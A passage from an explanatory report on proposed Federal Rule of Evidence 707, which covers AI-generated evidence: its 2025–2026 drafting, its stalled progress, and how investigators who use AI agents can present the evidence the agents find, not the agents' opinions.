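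Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the expert standard to such output. Federal judges' rule-making bodies published it for comment in August 2025 (Proskauer, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to recommend action and revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" rather than anything "machine-generated". The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require the party using the evidence to notify the other side. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof of reliability. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests, which for an investigating agent would measure error rates on cases like the one in court.

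The draft has little momentum. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

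For now, an investigator who expects to testify can mostly avoid the problem by using the model to find evidence and then presenting the evidence itself. The scheduled task on the clerk's laptop exists whether or not a model found it, and the forensic specialist can explain to a jury what it does. If the investigator presents an agent's opinion about which group was behind the break-in, there is no such object to examine, and the court would have to judge how reliable the agent is.
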